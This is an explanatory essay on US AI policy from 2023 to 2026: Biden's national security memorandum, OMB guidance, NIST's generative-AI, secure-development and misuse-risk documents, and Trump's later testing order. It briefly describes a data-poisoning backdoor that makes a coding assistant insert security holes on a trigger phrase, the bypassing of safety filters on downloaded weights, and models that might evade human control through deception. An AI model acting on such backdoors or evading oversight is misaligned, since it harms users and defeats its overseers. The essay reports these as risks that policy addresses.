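In the part on safety, Biden made the AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST, the main government contact for companies that wanted their models tested. Within 180 days it was to try to test at least two of the most advanced models before their release. It would check whether they could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, act maliciously without human direction, or automate the development of other dangerous models. Mowshowitz was pleased that the last of these was included. But he thought the institute should test whichever models were worth testing instead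 of aiming for a number, and he called it "really dumb" to leave nuclear risks to the Energy Department.

Mowshowitz's main objection was that companies could refuse government testing. "What do they plan to do when Meta says no?" he asked. Biden gave no answer in the memorandum. Requiring developers to hand over their models for testing would have gone much further than the order's reporting requirement.

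The memorandum listed risks that agency heads had to manage in their agencies' own use of AI, including physical harm, discrimination, data leaks and poor performance. Mowshowitz asked, "Did anyone else notice what is not on that list?" He didn't answer, but he presumably meant the loss of human control over AI. He skimmed the instructions on hiring and procurement because, he wrote, "Life is too short."

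The detailed restrictions were in a companion document, the Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security. It prohibited agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to remove humans from actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. Mowshowitz quoted the framework's title but did not discuss these prohibitions.

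Biden gave the State Department 120 days to write a strategy for international policy, which Mowshowitz saw as a delay ("Can, meet kick"). He wanted the United States to bring China into its efforts, and he took the repeated references to "allies and partners" and to "competitors" as a plan for an AI race and a cold war.

Mowshowitz concluded that, apart from a few such signals, the memorandum was mostly a "nothingburger". That seems fair for AI companies, which were asked only to cooperate voluntarily, but less so for the armed forces and intelligence agencies, which had to obey the framework's prohibitions. He also predicted that Kamala Harris would mostly keep the memorandum if she won and that Donald Trump mostly would not. The 120-day and 180-day deadlines fell on 21 February and 22 April 2025, after Trump took office.

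### What Trump kept

M-24-10 outlasted the order by a little over ten weeks. The AI in Government Act had required OMB to issue such guidance, so the memo did not depend on the order alone. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, rescinded and replaced M-24-10 on 3 April 2025. By then, M-24-10's minimum practices had been in force for about four months.

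Agencies still had to have chief AI officers, publish annual inventories and write compliance plans. OMB merged the two risk categories into one, "high-impact AI", and kept a set of minimum practices for it. If an agency classed the fraud model as high-impact, it would need a plan to suspend the model when it performed badly, and would have to stop using it altogether if the agency couldn't properly mitigate the risks.

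The tone and some of the controls changed. OMB told agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" and to make the most of American AI products. It also told them to let agency heads delegate decisions about accepting risk to officials throughout the agency. Under M-24-10, only the chief AI officer could grant a waiver or decide that a listed use was not risky.

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, judged that the new memo largely continued the old one. The Federation of American Scientists also found similarities but considered the new approach more flexible and more dependent on each agency. OMB's separate guidance on buying AI changed more sharply. Goodman (2025), in *Accelerating AI in the US Government*, argued that Trump's version "all but erases" Biden's. OMB added another procurement memo in December 2025, meant to keep biased AI out of government. Hickok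 (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objected that it lets vendors evaluate themselves and does little about existing contracts.

M-25-21 again leaves national security systems to other policies. In a footnote, OMB refers agencies to guidelines from the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence, but not to Biden's memorandum. Trump's revocation of the order did not automatically cancel the memorandum, which was a separate document. No public notice confirms that he has rescinded or replaced it, so its status is unclear.

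## NIST's draft guidance and the 180- and 270-day announcements

OMB could order agencies to stop using risky AI, but NIST had no such power over the companies that build it. Section 4.1 of Biden's order gave NIST 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to write guidelines for them. In *On the Executive Order*, Mowshowitz thought this work was very important. He liked that the section focused on serious harm from misuse and left out "everything bagel concerns", the unrelated causes that governments tend to add to a policy. The section didn't mention existential risk, but he considered it implied.

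He was less happy with the schedule, which gave NIST 270 days just to launch an initiative to create guidance for evaluating dangerous capabilities. He called the delay "unfortunate, but not unreasonable". NIST also had to establish guidelines on generative AI, secure development and red-team testing by the same date.

### The four April drafts

NIST published drafts of four documents on 29 April, the day of the White House's 180-day announcement. All four were early, since one was due in late June and the others in July. NIST (2024) asked for comments by 2 June, which left less than eight weeks for revisions before the July deadline.

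AI 600-1 is a guide for organisations that build or use generative AI. It supplements NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary 2023 document that divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2024) counted 12 risks and more than 400 possible actions in the draft. The risks included help with chemical or biological weapons, false answers, copyright violations, biased output and environmental damage. A hospital that wanted a chatbot to answer patients' questions would pick out the relevant risks, such as bad medical advice and leaks of patient data, test for them before launch, and decide who had the authority to switch the chatbot off.

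Mowshowitz had been glad not to find this kind of broad mix in section 4.1. In NIST's defence, most organisations that might use the guide were never going to build the most powerful models, and a hospital has more reason to worry about a wrong dose than about a weapon. But a developer of such a model would have had to find the advice on weapons among hundreds of other suggestions.

SP 800-218A is for organisations that develop AI models, build products with them or buy them. *Department of Commerce announces new actions related to Executive Order on AI* (2024), by the law firm Orrick, explains that it adds advice on AI, including on malicious training data, to NIST's existing framework for secure software. An attacker might, for example, publish code online that teaches a programming assistant to insert a security hole whenever a certain phrase appears. NIST advised developers to record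 where their data came from, check it for tampering and protect their model's weights. It did not address whether a properly trained and well-protected model might still be dangerous to release.

AI 100-4 surveys ways to identify AI-generated images, recordings and text, including watermarks, metadata that records a file's history, and software that detects AI output. It also covers ways to prevent AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Developers and online platforms can use the survey to choose among these methods. None is sufficient alone, because people can remove a watermark or use a model that never adds one. NIST also launched a series of challenges to develop better ways to tell human content from AI content.

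In 2023, Mowshowitz had called the labelling of AI content the "clear lowest-bar test" for a policy, and he didn't expect it to be difficult or expensive. He noted that the order didn't require watermarks, which he presumed was beyond a president's power, but he expected a requirement to follow. The order set up a report, then guidance, then more guidance, then a possible change to the rules for government purchases, which he described as "how you control risks, federal government bureaucracy style".

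AI 100-5 is a plan for international AI standards, mostly about what the US government should do. NIST listed subjects it thought were ready for standards, such as shared terminology and testing methods, and suggested how agencies could work on them with companies and other countries.

Gabby Miller called the four reports "substantial but incremental" in *NIST Unveils Draft Guidance Reports Following Biden's AI Executive Order* (2024). A private developer could ignore all of them without breaking any law. The guidance could still affect companies indirectly, for example if a customer wrote it into a contract or a court used it to judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care. Thierer had feared this kind of back-door regulation when Biden signed the order.

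### Final versions and a new draft

NIST finished three of the four documents by 26 July and cut the list of actions in AI 600-1 to just over 200. These three documents were among five products that Commerce announced that day, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). The other two were Dioptra, free software for testing how well a model withstands attacks, and a first draft of AI 800-1. NIST (2025) dates the final version of the synthetic content report to 20 November.

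| Document | 29 April 2024 | 26 July 2024 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 600-1, generative AI risks | Draft | Final | |
| SP 800-218A, secure development | Draft | Final | |
| AI 100-5, global standards | Draft | Final | |
| AI 100-4, synthetic content | Draft | Still a draft | Final, November 2024 |
| AI 800-1, misuse of powerful models | | First draft | Second draft, January 2025 |

AI 800-1 was the closest of these documents to Mowshowitz's main concerns. It came from the US AI Safety Institute and covered only dual-use foundation models. Its advice was organised around seven objectives, from anticipating misuse to telling the public about it. The institute published a second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), five days before Trump revoked the order.

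### One biological threat, step by step

Suppose a company plans to train a model much larger than its last one and worries that the new model could help someone grow and release a dangerous virus. Under AI 800-1, the company would describe before training who might try this, what help they would need, and how many people they could harm. It would then estimate the new model's abilities from those of similar existing models.

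The second objective is to plan, by deciding how much risk would be unacceptable and what the company would do if the model came close to that level, such as delaying the release. The third is to prevent theft of the model's weights, because a thief could remove the safeguards. A company that can't protect a model with such abilities should improve its security before training one.

Next, the company measures the risk. It might ask 100 volunteers with no training in biology to plan the growth of a harmless virus that poses similar technical problems. Half use only the internet, and the other half can also use the model. If five people in the first group succeed and nine in the second, the success rate rises from 10 to 18 percent. But the standard error of that difference is about seven percentage points, so the result could easily be due to chance. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting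 a real effect of that size, the company would need nearly 300 people in each group. The institute didn't specify how large an increase would make the model too dangerous, so the company would have to judge the result against its own limit.

Standard benchmarks are cheaper than trials with volunteers, but many measure safety poorly. In *AI #76*, from August 2024, Mowshowitz discussed a meta-analysis by Dan Hendrycks, Richard Ren and others, who found that about half of safety benchmarks failed to measure progress in safety. Models often did better on those benchmarks simply because they were more capable. On tests of knowledge useful for weapons, more capable models tended to get worse safety scores. Mowshowitz concluded that such problems would keep getting harder and that current techniques would stop working.

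The fifth objective is to manage the risk before release. The company could train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its answers or limit who can use it, and then ask a red team to get around these safeguards. If too much risk remained, it should not release the model in that form. In *AI #64*, Mowshowitz argued that Llama Guard, Meta's filter for its Llama models, could work only if it always stood between the user and the model. That depends on how the company releases the model, because anyone who downloads the weights can run it without the filter.

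After release, the company should watch for misuse and respond to it, for example by closing accounts or withdrawing the model. This too is much harder with downloaded weights, which the company cannot monitor or recall. Finally, it should publish what it has learned about the risks and safeguards, without giving details that would help an attacker.

Some protection has to come from outside AI companies. Mowshowitz had written in 2023 that the world would need tighter control of biological synthesis even if nobody built another AI system. The April announcement included a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA. Unlike AI 800-1, it came with a condition on federal money, since agencies that fund life-science research would require grant recipients to buy from suppliers that follow it. In the virus example, screening might catch the buyer's order whichever model they had used.

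### Too much responsibility, or too little

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that AI 800-1 put responsibility in the wrong place. It warned in *NIST AI Guidelines Misplace Responsibility For Managing Risks* that "the government cure may be worse than the AI disease". The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) called the approach to risk assessment too restrictive and feared it would hurt open-source development.

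Developers can't control everything a user does, but only they can test a model before anyone else has it. The institute kept them as the main audience for its second draft and added advice for others in the supply chain. It also put more weight on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. This partly answers the open-source objection, since a developer needn't treat a model as dangerous just because it repeats textbook information.

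The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risk of extinction from AI, found the draft too narrow. In *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), it commended the work on malicious users but asked for future guidance on accidents and misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. In the virus example, every step begins with a person who wants to cause harm, so a company could follow all of them without checking whether the model would act dangerously on its own. The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model included models that might evade human control through deception, so the AI Safety Institute had grounds to cover this risk. Misuse was easier to start with because a company can at least describe an attacker and test how much the model would help them.

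### Mowshowitz on voluntary standards

Mowshowitz has no confirmed comment on these NIST documents or on the April and July progress announcements. His first weekly post after the April drafts, *AI #62* (2024), opens with a mysterious new chatbot and the debate over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety measures from developers of the largest models. He also wrote a detailed post on the bill.

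In *AI #64*, Mowshowitz did defend one result of the order, a Department of Homeland Security advisory board on AI and critical infrastructure whose members included executives from large AI companies. Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz treated their willingness to join as evidence of a plot by big companies against open source. Mowshowitz found this absurd, since the board's purpose was to help protect infrastructure from attack. He also mocked the department for quoting the philosopher Martin Heidegger to explain why AI was not an extinction risk.

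His fullest argument about voluntary standards is in *AI #76*, where he discussed a Senate bill to give the AI Safety Institute a basis in law. After skimming the bill, he noted that companies could ignore its standards if they found them inconvenient, but he still thought it "of vital importance" to authorise and fund the institute. He argued that a voluntary system would let officials see more of what companies were doing and build their own tools and expertise. If a company such as Meta refused to take part, the public and the government would learn something about it, and Congress could make the system less voluntary later. He worried that a weak law might replace a better one, but he had expected nothing from Congress in 2024.

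Britain had already found that such cooperation could be unreliable. Its government had asked the leading companies for early access to their models, and according to Mowshowitz in *AI #64*, only Google DeepMind had provided it. MIRI had just withdrawn its claim that the other companies had broken explicit promises. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but thought those companies had certainly given the impression that they would cooperate.

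The American institute did better. In *AI #76*, Mowshowitz complained that a headline had presented OpenAI's talks with the institute as a pledge. Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give the institute access to new models before release. It and its British counterpart tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. These agreements and tests support his case that a voluntary system is worth having, though both companies could have declined.

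### What counted as complete

The White House announced in April that agencies had completed every 180-day action on schedule, and in July it made the same claim for the 270-day actions. The April list covered health care, labor standards and the electricity grid, among other subjects, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). The completed actions Mintz discussed included NIST's guide to generative AI risks, which was still a draft. Since the guide wasn't due until July, the White House could fairly present the draft as early progress.

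The July claim is harder to accept in full. Biden had told NIST to "establish" guidelines for red-team tests of dual-use foundation models within 270 days. NIST cited that instruction as the basis for AI 800-1 in its notice of 15 January 2025, which Justia (2025) republished. On 26 July 2024 the document was still a first draft, open for comment until 9 September. The claim is easier to accept for the evaluation initiative that Mowshowitz had found slow, because NIST only had to launch it.

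On 30 October 2024, the order's first anniversary, the White House said that agencies had completed every action due that year, more than 100 in all. That total is consistent with Stanford HAI's count of tasks with deadlines, but it included AI 800-1 and the cloud proposal, which were still drafts, as well as finished documents such as SP 800-218A.

### From the AI Safety Institute to classified tests

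Trump's revocation of the order did not withdraw NIST's final documents, which companies can still use. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, Trump told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework. AI 800-1 was still a draft when he revoked the order. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) records that the institute commented on the second draft in March 2025, about seven weeks after the revocation. An online catalogue entry, TrustThink's *NIST AI 800-1 2pd* (2025), still listed it as a draft that September.

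In June 2025 Commerce renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", as Platformer reported in *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The institute's standards had been voluntary, so any limits were ones that companies had accepted. Less than a year later, officials alarmed by AI's growing ability to find security holes gave the center the job of reviewing new models.

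Trump went further on 2 June 2026 with an order on AI and cybersecurity. It gave NIST and other agencies two months to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities to determine which were "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily give the government access to such models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days. The order expressly ruled out a mandatory license.

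CSIS saw little appetite for regulation in this, as the title of *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost* suggests. Mowshowitz, by contrast, argued in a post that month that the arrangement amounted to a licensing system, because no leading company could risk refusing. If he is right, the government had an answer to his 2024 question about what it would do "when Meta says no". Transformer's *Trump’s AI executive order was inevitable* also predicted immense pressure on companies to comply, but pointed out that the order didn't explain what would happen if a model failed.

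The secrecy troubled Mowshowitz more than the testing. He accepted that officials might have to hide individual test questions to keep developers from training models on them, but he wanted the general method and the results to be public. He also wanted the civilian center to run the tests instead of the National Security Agency, because he expected spy agencies to put their own capabilities first. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, guessed that officials were hiding the method because they couldn't agree on a better threshold than 10^26 operations.

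The test was also narrower than AI 800-1, covering hacking but not biological weapons. Even for hacking, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) doubted that tests before release would help for long. Researchers had already reproduced similar skills in finding security holes using models whose weights anyone can download.

Mowshowitz still preferred Trump's 2026 order to doing nothing. But he thought that SB 1047 and the parts of Biden's order on the most advanced models had been harder for a government to abuse, and that the chance to regulate in that more careful way had passed. He wanted Congress to replace Trump's order with a law as soon as possible, partly because he didn't know what the next president would do with the order in 2029.
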